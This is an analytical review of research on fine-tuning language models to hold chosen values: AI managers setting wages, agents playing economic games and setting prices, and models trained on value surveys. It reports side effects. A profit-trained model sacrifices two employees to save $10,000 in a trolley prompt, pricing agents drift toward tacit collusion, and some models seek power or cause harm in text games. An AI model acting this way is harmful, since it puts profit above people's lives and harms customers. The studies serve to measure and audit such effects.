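An AI manager that misses its target profile can still make the right decision. In one problem from the study's appendix, the manager chooses among four wages. Consumers gain $1,290 and society gains $1,563 whatever the wage, so the choice depends only on the outcomes for shareholders and employees.

The scores in the table below are simplified by setting ρ to 1, which turns the CES formula into a weighted sum. This is necessary because option 2 gives shareholders a small loss, and a negative number raised to a fractional power is generally not a real number. Each score is the shareholder weight times the shareholders' outcome plus the employee weight times the employees' outcome. For option 1 under the original weights, that is 0.339 × 1,486 + 0.381 × 989 ≈ 881.

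| Option | Wage | Shareholders | Employees | Score, original | Score, prompted for profit | Score, fine-tuned for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.19 | $1,486 | $989 | 881 | 1,261 | 1,350 |
| 2 | $11.32 | −$31 | $2,507 | **945** | 1,020 | 649 |
| 3 | $7.07 | $2,029 | $446 | 858 | **1,347** | **1,601** |
| 4 | $8.03 | $1,564 | $912 | 878 | 1,274 | 1,386 |

Under the original weights, the highest wage (option 2) ranks first, even though shareholders make a loss. Under the fine-tuned weights, the lowest wage (option 3) ranks first, which is also the profit firm's preferred option. The fine-tuned model's shareholder weight is 0.27 below its target, but this does not change the decision.

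A wage rise moves money from shareholders to employees dollar for dollar, so in this simplified version the lowest wage scores highest whenever shareholders have a larger weight than employees, whether 0.51 and 0.49 or 1 and 0. The prompted weights therefore favour option 3 as well. The replies Foster describes show that real choices are noisier, and weights much further apart should produce the intended choice more reliably. Decisions about quantity are more sensitive to the exact weights. More output means more paid work, so any weight left on employees would tend to push output above the most profitable level.

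The symmetric model has the opposite problem, because it came closest to its target but could still decide this case wrongly. With equal weights and ρ at 0.75, the target formula favours the most even division, which is option 1 at $8.19. The fine-tuned weights lean slightly toward employees. If ρ is 0.912, as in the later draft's table, and the $31 loss counts as zero, option 2 scores about 361 and option 1 about 331 (leaving out the two constant groups and the final power, which do not affect the order). The firm wanted an even split but would then get a wage that wipes out its profit. If ρ is 0.333, as in the earlier draft, option 1 wins.

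The problem would not show whether the training worked for the non-profit, because the non-profit wants the highest wage and the original model's weights already favour that. An audit needs problems on which the original and target profiles lead to different decisions. Otherwise, auditors will credit the training with decisions the model would have made anyway.

### What else the training changed

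Foster and Rawski also tested the models on questions unrelated to setting wages or prices. One was a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley is heading for a box containing $10,000 of shareholder profit. Pulling a lever saves the money but diverts the trolley toward two employees who are tied up and, according to the prompt, perform poorly at work. The profit model pulled the lever in all 20 runs, while the original, symmetric and non-profit models never did.

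This striking contrast is weaker evidence than 20 runs suggest, because every run used the same prompt at a temperature of 0.01. The result is closer to one observation per model than to 20. The prompt also mentions shareholder profit or returns several times, and the profit model had just been trained on 10,000 answers arguing for the option that was best for shareholders. It may have learned to endorse whatever the text links to shareholders, without weighing the lives. Replacing the shareholders' money with a stranger's, or the employees with passers-by, would help to distinguish this narrow verbal habit from a general disregard for people, though neither would be acceptable in a model that makes decisions about staff.

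Each model also completed the Short Dark Tetrad 100 times. This questionnaire measures Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism in people. The profit model scored higher than the original on psychopathy, while the non-profit model scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism. The symmetric model stayed close to the original, and no model differed on sadism. Foster and Rawski call the effects moderate and the analysis exploratory. They did not correct for making twelve comparisons, and repeating one questionnaire 100 times gives little evidence of how the models would answer a different one.

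The slides by Foster and Rawski also report results from a second questionnaire, the HEXACO-100, a 100-item personality inventory. The symmetric model differed significantly from the original on 24 items, the profit model on 73 and the non-profit model on 76. The non-profit model's agreement with a statement about refusing to use flattery to get a raise fell from 4.82 to 1.98, and its agreement with wanting to live in an expensive neighbourhood rose from 1.06 to 3.73. Foster and Rawski link these answers to "dark triad" traits, although the same model had scored lower than the original on two of those three traits in the first questionnaire.

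The training clearly changed how the models answer questions about themselves, but what this means for their decisions is uncertain. Huang and colleagues found that a values questionnaire predicted models' choices poorly, and personality items written for humans may predict them even less well. Foster told Ivey Business School that changing how a model thinks about profit also gives it more "psychopathic tendencies". One trolley prompt and one scale from a questionnaire are weak evidence for so general a claim, but they are enough reason for a firm to check for this effect.

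### How far the result reaches

Foster and Rawski report that the improvement carried over to test problems they describe as unseen. But the same program generated both the training and test problems, drawing figures from the same narrow ranges (the demand intercept α, for instance, was always between 17.5 and 18.5) and describing the same three decisions with the same four outcomes. The test was therefore easy, though it used held-out problems in the sense used so far.

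Some details of the test remain unclear. In the earlier draft, Foster and Rawski write that the training answers used the scenarios from the prompting study. That study also supplied test problems in the later draft. They do not make clear whether the trained models received the identity prompts during the final test. If they did, the fine-tuned row shows the combined effect of prompt and training.

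No experiment checked whether the trained priorities appear in other business decisions, such as refunds or layoffs. The trolley problem is the only test of a choice outside the training task, and there the profit model applied its priority in a way that hardly any firm would want. Each of the 1,000 problems had its own prompt, so the average does not depend on a single phrasing, but Foster and Rawski do not report giving a model the same problem in several wordings. They also do not report training the models later for another purpose, so it is unknown whether the change would persist.

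The experiment's dollar figures for every group are its hardest feature to reproduce elsewhere. Refund staff know what a refund costs, but not how much goodwill a refusal would lose or how much the money matters to the customer. Foster and Rawski acknowledge that real consequences are often uncertain and contested, and that many organisations never agree on a coherent set of priorities. A firm that knows its weights and the dollar value of every outcome hardly needs a trained model, because a spreadsheet can apply the formula without error. Training would be more useful for cases in which a customer describes a situation without figures. A follow-up study could replace the dollar amounts in the same 1,000 problems with descriptions of the consequences and measure how much of the improvement remains.

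The later portfolio study offers some further support. Buchanan and Foster report that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen attitude to risk. They measure preferences more directly, from the model's internal scores for each option instead of counts of its choices, which should make the estimates less vulnerable to random mistakes. In a post about the study, Buchanan (2026) says that six open-weight models compared a range of portfolios with one with an expected return of 10 and a risk of 30. All six accepted more risk only for a higher expected return. She argues that researchers should establish whether models have consistent preferences before asking whether anyone can impose new ones. The models' preferences shifted between prompts, so a risk attitude trained under one prompt might not hold under another.

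### Foster's advice to firms

In the article from Ivey Business School, Foster recommends three steps, starting with an audit of the model a firm already uses. He points to his public leaderboard, which scores how rationally leading models handle economic trade-offs. The score can help a firm rule out erratic models, but it does not show whose interests a model's decisions favour. An AI manager that always paid the highest wage could be perfectly rational and still be wrong for a profit-maximising firm.

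The second step is to write down the firm's values before configuring any tools. Foster says that most firms have not done this in enough detail to tell a model exactly what to do. For the refund desk, the firm would have to go beyond "be fair to customers" and decide how many dollars it would give up to save a customer one dollar, and whether that number changes for a customer in hardship.

If a firm fine-tunes a model, Foster advises keeping a copy of the original and watching for changes beyond the task it was trained for. The comparison with the original should include questions unlike those in the training set, because testing on the 1,000 business problems would never have revealed that the profit model would sacrifice two employees for $10,000. Foster also says a firm can use a successfully trained model for as long as it needs the task done. This goes further than his evidence, since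 the experiment tested each model only once after training.

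## Training on economic games, testing on driving dilemmas and price setting

Foster and Rawski trained and tested their AI manager on the same three business decisions. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on one economic game and tested it on other games, on dilemmas about self-driving cars and on price setting between two firms. Their study is therefore one of the few direct tests of whether training transfers to different kinds of decisions. The two profiles they trained the model to match come from economic theory, not from a real organisation.

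### One game under two formulas

The training game is a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees that choice before responding. Players get R points each if both cooperate and P each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. T is always the largest, followed by R, P and S, so the second player always earns more by defecting.

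The original GPT-4o responded little to these incentives. Across six versions of the game, it cooperated 97% of the time as first player and returned the other player's cooperation 98% of the time. People who played the game in an earlier experiment did so 30% and 31% of the time, respectively.

Lu and colleagues trained one version of the model to be purely self-interested and another to be "moral", in a sense that comes from Immanuel Kant: it also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Let V(x, y) be the average number of points an agent earns when it follows strategy x and the other player follows strategy y, with the agent equally likely to move first or second. If ŷ is what the agent expects the other player to do, the two formulas are:

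self-interested score = V(x, ŷ)

moral score = (1 − κ) × V(x, ŷ) + κ × V(x, x)

V(x, x) is what the agent would earn if the other player copied its strategy. The weight κ was 0.5, so the moral agent's formula gives equal weight to its expected points and this hypothetical result. Neither formula gives direct weight to the other player's points.

In one game from the study, T is 90, R is 81, P is 38 and S is 34. The agent expects others to behave as people did in the earlier experiment, where 33% cooperated when they moved first, 28% returned cooperation, and 11% cooperated after a defection. Suppose the agent cooperates when it moves first and defects when it moves second. It expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points as first player and 0.33 × 90 + 0.67 × 38 = 55.16 as second player, for an average of 51.16. If both players used this strategy, one would get 34 and the other 90, an average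 of 62.

| Strategy | Expected points (self-interested score) | Points if both players use it | Moral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, defect as second player | **51.2** | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, return cooperation, defect after defection | 49.7 | 81 | **65.3** |
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

The self-interested agent should choose the first strategy and the moral agent the second. The five strategies missing from the table score lower than these two on both measures. Lu and colleagues give only the self-interested solution for this game, and the moral scores here come from applying their formula to the same payoffs.

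### 400 worked answers

Each agent learned from 400 examples through supervised fine-tuning. Each example contained a system prompt describing the agent's goals, a game with its own payoffs, and a written solution. The solution worked through the expected points and ended with three digits, one for each decision, where 1 meant cooperate and 0 meant defect. A program calculated the answers from the formulas, so nobody had to label them. For 320 of the 400 examples, Lu and colleagues kept only games in which the right answer differed from the choices of other types of player, such as an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality.

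A model could get most of the self-interested agent's training answers right by always writing 1, 0, 0, without calculating anything. The second and third digits are 0 in every example because defecting always pays more for the second player. Only the first digit can vary, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they included many games in which it is 1.

### Results in the trained game and two others

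Lu and colleagues tested the agents on six versions of the prisoner's dilemma and on two games that the training did not include. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money, which then grows, and the other player returns a share or keeps it all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split and the other accepts or rejects it, with rejection leaving both with very little. Each agent played every version 50 times.

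| Decision | Original | Prompted to be self-interested | Trained to be self-interested | Trained to be moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperates as first player | 97% | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Dilemma: returns cooperation | 98% | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 2% | 34% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust: invests | 97% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust: returns a share | 95% | 97% | 55% | 88% |
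| Ultimatum: proposes an equal split | 96% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum: accepts an unequal split | 92% | 95% | 56% | 49% |

When GPT-4o was the second player in the dilemma and was prompted to be purely self-interested, it still returned cooperation in almost every run, but after training it never did. As in Foster and Rawski's study, though, the prompt described the preference only in general terms and did not state the formula.

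The first player's decisions look more like a habit. Under the self-interested formula and the expectations used in training, cooperating first is the better choice in only one of the six test games, yet the trained agent did so in all of them. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent may have made this error because many training games had this answer. The test also limited replies to 20 characters, so the agent could not write out the calculation it had practised.

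In the trust game, training made the self-interested agent return money less often, as intended, but it still did so more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, training moved the agent away from self-interested play. A self-interested player should accept any offer that beats rejection, and the original model usually did. The trained agent rejected the offer in all 50 runs when accepting would have earned it 15 points and rejecting earned it 10. A learned tendency to write 0 for the second player would explain why the figures fell in both games, but not why the agent accepted 96% of offers of 30 points and only 24% of offers of 25.

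The moral agent is harder to judge because the original model already cooperated so much. The most informative version of the game has T at 90, R at 45, P at 15 and S at 10. Two players who each exploit the other in one role and give way in the other role average 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation, so exploitation scores higher under the moral formula. The moral agent returned cooperation in only 32% of runs, compared with 90% for the original model, which suggests that it had learned something more specific than being nice.

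Lu and colleagues also estimated each agent's κ from its choices in all three games. The moral agent's κ rose from the original model's 0.05 to 0.41, not far from the target of 0.5. The self-interested agent's κ also rose, to 0.17, although its target was 0.

Removing the cues about the agent's identity changed some of these results. The self-interested agent returned money in 9% of trust games instead of 55%, and the moral agent accepted 86% of unequal splits instead of 49%. Lu and colleagues say the cues had limited impact, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. A firm that edits its system prompt after the second audit could see shifts of this size.

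An organisation that wanted a self-interested agent would have done better to choose another model than to train this one. Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the dilemma or returned money, and they accepted every unequal split. Leng's advice to consider switching models as well as adjusting them makes sense here.

### Which self-driving car to buy

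The car dilemmas differ much more from the training game, since they have no points and no opposing player. Lu and colleagues took them from a 2016 survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, and asked each model to imagine riding with a family member or a coworker when 20 pedestrians appear on the road. The car can stay on course and kill the pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passengers. Each model then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to buy a car that saves the most lives and a car that protects its passengers at all costs.

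| Average willingness to buy | Life-saving car, coworker | Life-saving car, family | Protective car, coworker | Protective car, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.4 | 65.8 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| Self-interested agent | 87.5 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Moral agent | 67.0 | 65.9 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| People | 36.5 | 27 | 41.3 | 46.4 |

The self-interested agent's willingness to buy the life-saving car drops from 87.5 to 20 when the passenger is a family member. With a mean of 20, the standard deviation of 40.1 over 200 runs is possible on this scale only if the agent refused outright (0) in about 160 runs and was completely willing (100) in about 40.

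Lu and colleagues interpret the drop as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes, but the formula doesn't support this. The agent is in the car whether the passenger is a coworker or a family member, so its own life is equally at risk, and the formula gives no weight to relatives. A self-interested buyer should also want the protective car, but the agent's willingness to buy it with family aboard was 0. Training on the prisoner's dilemma changed the answers, in a direction nobody could have predicted from the target profile.

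The moral agent gave nearly the same rating for family and coworkers, as expected from a rule that treats everyone alike. But the original model's ratings were only about six points apart, so training had little to change. When Lu and colleagues asked whether a car should kill one passenger or ten pedestrians, all three models called swerving the moral choice in every run, so these questions couldn't distinguish them.

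### Two firms setting prices

The pricing test is closer to what a business might delegate to an AI agent. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers shift toward the cheaper one. Given a price p₁ for firm 1 and p₂ for firm 2, firm 1 sells:

q₁ = 100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. Economists call it tacit collusion when rival firms keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, and it can bring trouble with regulators.

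Each AI agent set a price in every round after seeing recent prices, its own profits and notes it had written to itself. Lu and colleagues used two prompts. The "collusive" one stressed long-run profit, which tends to discourage price cuts. The "competitive" one encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting the rival increases sales. They ran every combination three times, for 300 rounds each, and the averages below cover the last 20 rounds of each run. The percentages, calculated from these averages, place each price on a scale from the competitive price (0%) to the monopoly price (100%).

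| Pair of agents | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original models | 1.838 (81%) | 1.528 (12%) | 0.310 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.726 (56%) | 1.475 (0%) | 0.252 |
| Two moral agents | 1.639 (37%) | 1.436 (−8%) | 0.203 |

Fine-tuning on four hundred examples from a game without prices lowered the prices the agents set under both prompts. It also made the agents less sensitive to the prompt, reducing its effect by about a fifth for the self-interested pair and a third for the moral pair, though most of the effect remained. A firm worried that a careless instruction could push its pricing agent toward collusion would welcome the reduction.

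The prompt still had a large effect. Switching from the collusive prompt to the competitive one lowered the moral agents' price by 0.203, slightly more than the 0.199 reduction from moral training under the collusive prompt. Two moral agents with the collusive prompt charged more than two original models with the competitive one. If a firm only wanted lower prices, rewriting the prompt would have achieved more than fine-tuning, at almost no cost.

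The moral agent's price also varied with its rival. Under the collusive prompt, it charged 1.683 against a self-interested agent and 1.639 against another moral agent. A firm can train its own agent but can't control the one its competitor uses. With only three runs per combination, and 20 closely related rounds in each, small differences like this one may be chance.

The moral agents' low prices also pose a theoretical problem. Lu and colleagues consider them consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt, but V(x, x) counts the firm's own profit and leaves out customers. Each firm earns about 34 per round if both charge the monopoly price, compared with 22 at the competitive price, so considering what would happen if both firms acted the same way should push prices up. Solving the moral formula for a single round of this market, with each firm expecting the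 other's actual price, gives a price of about 1.71. Under the competitive prompt, however, the moral agents charged 1.436, below even the self-interested price.

Perhaps the training taught the model to behave like a person described as moral, who wouldn't overcharge. Many firms would be happy with that, but if so, the result is hard to predict from the target profile. An organisation that chose this formula to get more cooperation with other firms would have got less of it.

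### Safety benchmarks

Lu and colleagues checked for side effects with four standard tests. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 0.37, about the same as before training. On XSTest, the fine-tuned model gave full answers to 96% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, compared with 92% for the original model with step-by-step reasoning. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, it answered 97% of questions correctly, both when the text contained the answer and when the right response was that there wasn't enough information.

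The largest change was on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. The score rose from 0.22 to 0.84. This is good for safety, but the training was not meant to alter this behaviour. Lu and colleagues don't explain why examples of the prisoner's dilemma would have this effect. They also report results for a single "fine-tuned model" without specifying whether it was the self-interested or the moral agent. A firm would need to know this, because the two agents made very different decisions elsewhere.

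### How similar the new task has to be

Lu and colleagues expect their approach to work when an organisation can express the decision as a well-defined numerical formula, the real task shares its structure with the training task, and the organisation values stable and interpretable behaviour. The second condition matters most for transfer, but it is vague. They cite the car dilemmas as sufficiently similar to the prisoner's dilemma, although those dilemmas have no payoffs, no opponent and no sequence of moves. If that counts as similar, the condition rules out very little. The pricing task is a better example, since each firm's profit depends on what the other does.

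An earlier project tested transfer over a much shorter distance. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Their model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet repeatedly. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), which builds on their method, gives the reward as:

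reward = game payoff + α × moral reward for the action

The number α sets how much the moral part counts. Suppose cooperating with a cooperative partner earns 3 points and exploiting that partner earns 4. With α at 1, a moral penalty of 2 for exploitation reduces its reward to 2, so training favours cooperation. Unlike Lu and colleagues' method, this needs no worked solutions, because the organisation only has to score what the model does. Tennant and colleagues tried different moral rewards, including utilitarian ones and deontological ones (based on duties or rules).

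*MoralReason* (2025) says that the trained behaviour carried over to similar games, but argues that the training and test games were too alike, and the training too long, to show that the model had generalised. That criticism also fits the prisoner's dilemma results of Lu and colleagues. It applies less to their pricing and car tests, where the difficulty is explaining the changes.

Results from a simple money game show that a close match on the training task can prove little. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) asked models to request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player receives the amount they request, and a player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. Most models requested 19 or 20, while people typically choose 17.

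Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a reconstruction of the answers and reasons of 108 people who had played this game. Afterwards, its answers were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The difference between the two distributions fell from 0.50 to 0.015, where 0 means they are identical. GPT-3.5 also came close, but its answers still differed significantly from the players'. When Gao and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o test later, the average request was 17.9 instead of 17.4, and the distribution had changed significantly. A model that matches its target in one audit may therefore match it less closely in the next.

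Lu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that superficial fine-tuning fails to generalise, which slightly overstates what it found. Gao and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned GPT-4o on any other game. They believe it only mimicked the human data, and they caution that its success does not indicate how it would handle new situations. The model that failed was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on a large collection of human decisions. Its answers in the money game varied, but they still differed significantly from people's, with a difference of 0.20. Broad training on human choices was therefore not enough to reproduce them in this game, at least for this model.

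*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) also tested situations in which a model's behaviour should stay the same. The researchers wanted the model to respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a harmful one. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a firm unless the firm leaves a market. If the firm's AI agent cares just as much about the rival burning $100, the rival can threaten to do that instead. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the firm is unharmed.

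Oesterheld and colleagues recorded a model's answers to harmful threats, then fine-tuned it to give the same answers to the matching harmless ones. The training target was the model's own earlier behaviour, so nobody had to write a formula for it. A refund desk could train a model in the same way to treat requests for store credit as it already treats requests for cash.

Fine-tuning and a step-by-step method both worked far better than a simple prompt. The step-by-step method uses one request to the model to detect a harmless threat, a second to rewrite it as a harmful one, and a third to respond to the rewritten version. It matched the intended responses about as well as fine-tuning did, but had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning and the simple prompt both caused strong unwanted changes on some evaluations and in some models. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for side effects using pointless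 threats, situations in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, and standard benchmarks.

Pointless threats help show whether a model has learned to respond to what the other side threatens or merely to the presence of a threat. Lu and colleagues could run a similar check by changing the order of the payoffs. If R were larger than T, a self-interested second player would earn more by returning cooperation, so the correct second digit would be 1 instead of the 0 that appeared in all 400 training answers. An agent that had learned the answer rather than how to compare payoffs would keep defecting.

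## Training on survey answers, testing on moral judgements

Lu and colleagues used a formula to calculate the right answer to every training game. Few organisations could write such a formula for their values, but a questionnaire is much easier to write. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained three small open-weight models to change their answers to a survey about values, then tested whether the models also judged other people's quarrels differently. Models' stated values are often a poor guide to their choices, so training on survey answers might not have changed these judgements. On average the judgements shifted, but very unevenly.

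### A survey with some of the answers changed

The survey uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's division of human values into ten kinds: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Nie and colleagues used a language model to write everyday first-person statements about these values, and the finished survey has 594 descriptions. Some express an opposing outlook, and the instructions for writing those ruled out words such as "not" and "never", so a model can't recognise them by the negation alone.

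Each model rated the descriptions from 1 to 6, which gave its original value profile. To lower a value such as benevolence, Nie and colleagues reduced the model's ratings for that value's descriptions and kept its ratings for the other nine values. They then trained the model on the altered answers using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. In the study's first version, each run took about three hours on a single graphics processor, which is little compute by the field's standards.

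Training on survey answers could change a model whatever the answers are, for example by making it more likely to reply with a bare number. Nie and colleagues therefore trained a control model on the same survey with its ratings unchanged, and compared the other models' judgements with the control's, which isolates the effect of the altered ratings. An organisation would also need to compare its fine-tuned model with the one it originally audited, because its customers will experience any effects of the survey format too.

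On descriptions left out of the training, the target value's rating fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon3 7B, 2.39 in LLaMA3.1 8B and 2.57 in Qwen3 8B, or about half of the five-point range. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.31 points in Falcon3, 0.56 in LLaMA3.1 and 0.18 in Qwen3. Qwen3 had the largest intended change and the smallest side effects, while LLaMA3.1's unintended changes were almost a quarter as large as its intended one. This was an easy test because, as in Foster and Rawski's study, the held-out problems closely resembled the training problems.

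### Verdicts on Reddit quarrels

The harder test used posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer had borrowed an infant car seat from friends. The writer's basement flooded, the repair workers threw the seat away, and the friends later asked for it back.

For each post, GPT-4o named the value that mattered most to the conflict, then predicted the verdicts of a person with a high standard for that value and a person with a low one. Each verdict was either that the writer was in the wrong, that the writer was not in the wrong, or neutral. This produced 2,902 labelled posts, between 13 and 500 for each value.

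Nie and colleagues did not have the models write out their verdicts. They read the probability that each model gave to the three possible answers and calculated a "probability gain":

gain = change in low-standard verdict − change in high-standard verdict + 0.5 × change in remaining verdict

Each change is the trained model's probability minus the control's. If training has reduced the weight a model gives to a value, it should assign the low-standard verdict a higher probability than the control does, so the gain should be positive.

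Suppose that in the car seat case, a person with a high standard of dependability would say the writer was in the wrong, and a person with a low standard would say the opposite. The probabilities here are invented:

| Verdict | Control | Trained to value benevolence less | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wrong (high standard) | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Not in the wrong (low standard) | 30% | 36% | +6 |
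| Neutral (remaining) | 10% | 14% | +4 |

The gain is 6 + 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 18 points. But "in the wrong" is still the most likely verdict, so the two models would give different answers only if the answers were sampled randomly.

A much smaller gain can change the verdict in a closer case. If the control gives 46% to "in the wrong", 44% to "not in the wrong" and 10% to neutral, and the trained model gives 45%, 46% and 9%, the gain is only 2.5 points, but the most likely verdict changes from "in the wrong" to "not in the wrong".

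The average gains were 5.08 points for Falcon3, 10.58 for LLaMA3.1 and 18.50 for Qwen3. These numbers look larger than the underlying shifts because a point of probability that moves directly from the high-standard verdict to the low-standard one counts twice, as a loss for the first and a gain for the second. A direct shift of 9.25 points could therefore produce Qwen3's average.

Nie and colleagues do not report how many verdicts flipped, and any such count would need a baseline, because verdicts also flip for other reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on reworded dilemmas. Edits that nudged the models toward one verdict flipped about 9% to 12% of their answers, and a change of perspective flipped more than 20%. If training a model to lower a value flipped 10% of verdicts, the effect would be no larger than that of describing the same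 dilemma in a slightly slanted way.

### Large gains for security, none for conformity

The weight of 0.5 on the remaining verdict is generous, since the midpoint between +1 and −1 is 0. Nie and colleagues repeated the calculation with a weight of 0. The table shows the results of this second calculation for each value, in percentage points, with the averages from both calculations at the bottom.

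| Value | Posts | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 14.7 | 24.8 | 8.6 |
| Stimulation | 13 | 10.8 | 22.4 | 34.2 |
| Hedonism | 20 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Achievement | 95 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 40.8 |
| Power | 243 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Security | 500 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 59.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | 1.7 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Tradition | 31 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −1.2 |
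| Benevolence | 500 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 13.8 |
| Universalism | 500 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 15.2 |
| Average (weight 0) | 2,902 | 6.13 | 9.74 | 18.93 |
| Average (weight 0.5) | 2,902 | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |

Changing the weight barely affects the averages, but it sometimes changes the conclusions about single values. With the original weight of 0.5, lowering conformity did not produce the intended shift in any of the three models, and the gain for power was statistically significant only in LLaMA3.1. With a weight of 0, the gain for power was significant in all three models, and Falcon3 had a small but significant gain for conformity.

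Security accounts for more than half of Qwen3's average. Without those 500 posts, the average in the stricter calculation would fall from 18.9 to about 10.4 points. The security result may also have a simpler explanation than a change in values. If GPT-4o gave most security posts the same low-standard verdict, a model could score a large gain just by becoming more likely to give that verdict to anyone. Testing the security-trained model on posts about other values would help to check this.

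Nie and colleagues also trained models to raise one value at a time, and the results give some support to the simpler explanation. Raising security moved Qwen3 2.5 points toward the low-standard verdict, the same direction as lowering it, when it should have moved the model toward the high-standard one. Falcon3 did the same, by 2.1 points.

Raising values generally had weak effects. The average shift toward the high-standard verdict was 0.6 points in Falcon3, 3.6 in LLaMA3.1 and 2.1 in Qwen3. The models may already have rated most of the values highly, leaving little room for an increase. This would fit Shen and colleagues' finding that models endorsed most of the values they were asked about. The weak effects are a serious limit for an organisation that wants its model to be more dependable or more careful, because that requires raising a value, and the strong effects came from lowering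 one.

The study's results are sensitive to the set-up. Its first version split the ten values into 20 narrower ones, based the training on seven sentences for each, and found average gains of 0.9 points in Falcon3, 2.9 in LLaMA3.1 and 11.4 in Qwen3. Lowering personal security in Falcon3 gave a gain of −6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for security as a whole in the later version. The two versions also group the posts differently, so the change in training data may not explain all of the difference in results. The three models still ranked in the same order in both versions.

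### How the survey describes a value

In the first version, Nie and colleagues attribute the failure of interpersonal conformity to a mismatch between the survey and the posts. The survey descriptions covered simple politeness, such as saying please and thank you or smiling at strangers. GPT-4o applied the same label to posts about much harder matters, such as setting boundaries with relatives or choosing between self-protection and family harmony. Training a model to give less weight to saying "please" would not obviously change its judgements on those matters.

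Results were better for dependability, with gains in all three models. Its descriptions mentioned keeping promises to friends and being there for others in times of need, and many of the posts were about that kind of obligation. A refund desk could repeat the mistake made with conformity if it trained a model on statements about courtesy to customers and expected it to become fairer about disputed claims.

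The later version tests another possible cause, namely whether a description presents a value as something people do or as restraint. Active descriptions use words such as "choose", "lead" and "create", while restrained ones use words such as "follow", "respect" and "avoid". Nie and colleagues had a language model rewrite restrained descriptions as actions and active ones as states, and told it to preserve the value. They conclude that this framing affects how far the training carries over to the models' judgements.

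Framing can't be the whole explanation, because the list of restrained words includes "safe", "secure" and "stable", yet security produced Qwen3's largest gain. The finding still matters for company policies, which are often restraints. "We respect the 30-day limit" and "I check the purchase date and decline claims made after 30 days" express the same rule, and a firm that trains on only one wording won't know whether the other would have worked better.

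### Choosing actions in adventure games

Nie and colleagues also tested the models on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which the player picks actions from a list. Unlike the Reddit test, this one records what a model chooses. It counts how often the model seeks power, breaks moral rules or harms other characters, and scales each count so that a player choosing at random scores 100.

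For this test, the researchers changed several values at once to create four profiles. One was meant to achieve a high game score, and the others to reduce power-seeking, moral violations or harm. The figures below come from the study's first version.

Training produced large changes in how Qwen3 played the games. The control model had a harm score of 193.5, nearly twice that of a random player. The profile designed to reduce power-seeking reduced harm the most, to 102.0, and lowered the power score from 128.3 to 102.2. The profile designed to reduce harm lowered the harm score only to 141.3.

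The fall in the total power-seeking score also came entirely from one of the four types of power that MACHIAVELLI measures. The score for what it calls utility power fell from 184.8 to 103.6, while the scores for money, physical power and social power all rose slightly.

In LLaMA3.1, the profile designed for a high score increased power-seeking, harm and moral violations, as expected, but lowered the average game score from 113.7 to 107.4. Nie and colleagues conclude that they were wrong about which values would help a model win. Falcon3 hardly changed under any of the profiles.

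### Why supervised fine-tuning won here

Nie and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and with activation steering applied at two different points in the models' layers. On the Reddit posts, supervised fine-tuning produced by far the largest average gains in this comparison, 10.5 points for LLaMA3.1 and 18.3 for Qwen3. The corresponding figures for DPO were −3.5 and 0.3, and the four steering results ranged from −0.3 to 1.2.

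Even here the ranking did not hold for every value. Qwen3 gained 8.3 points for universalism with DPO and 8.1 for security with one form of steering. Most other results were close to zero or negative, which could mean that the methods are weak or that these versions were poorly suited to survey data.

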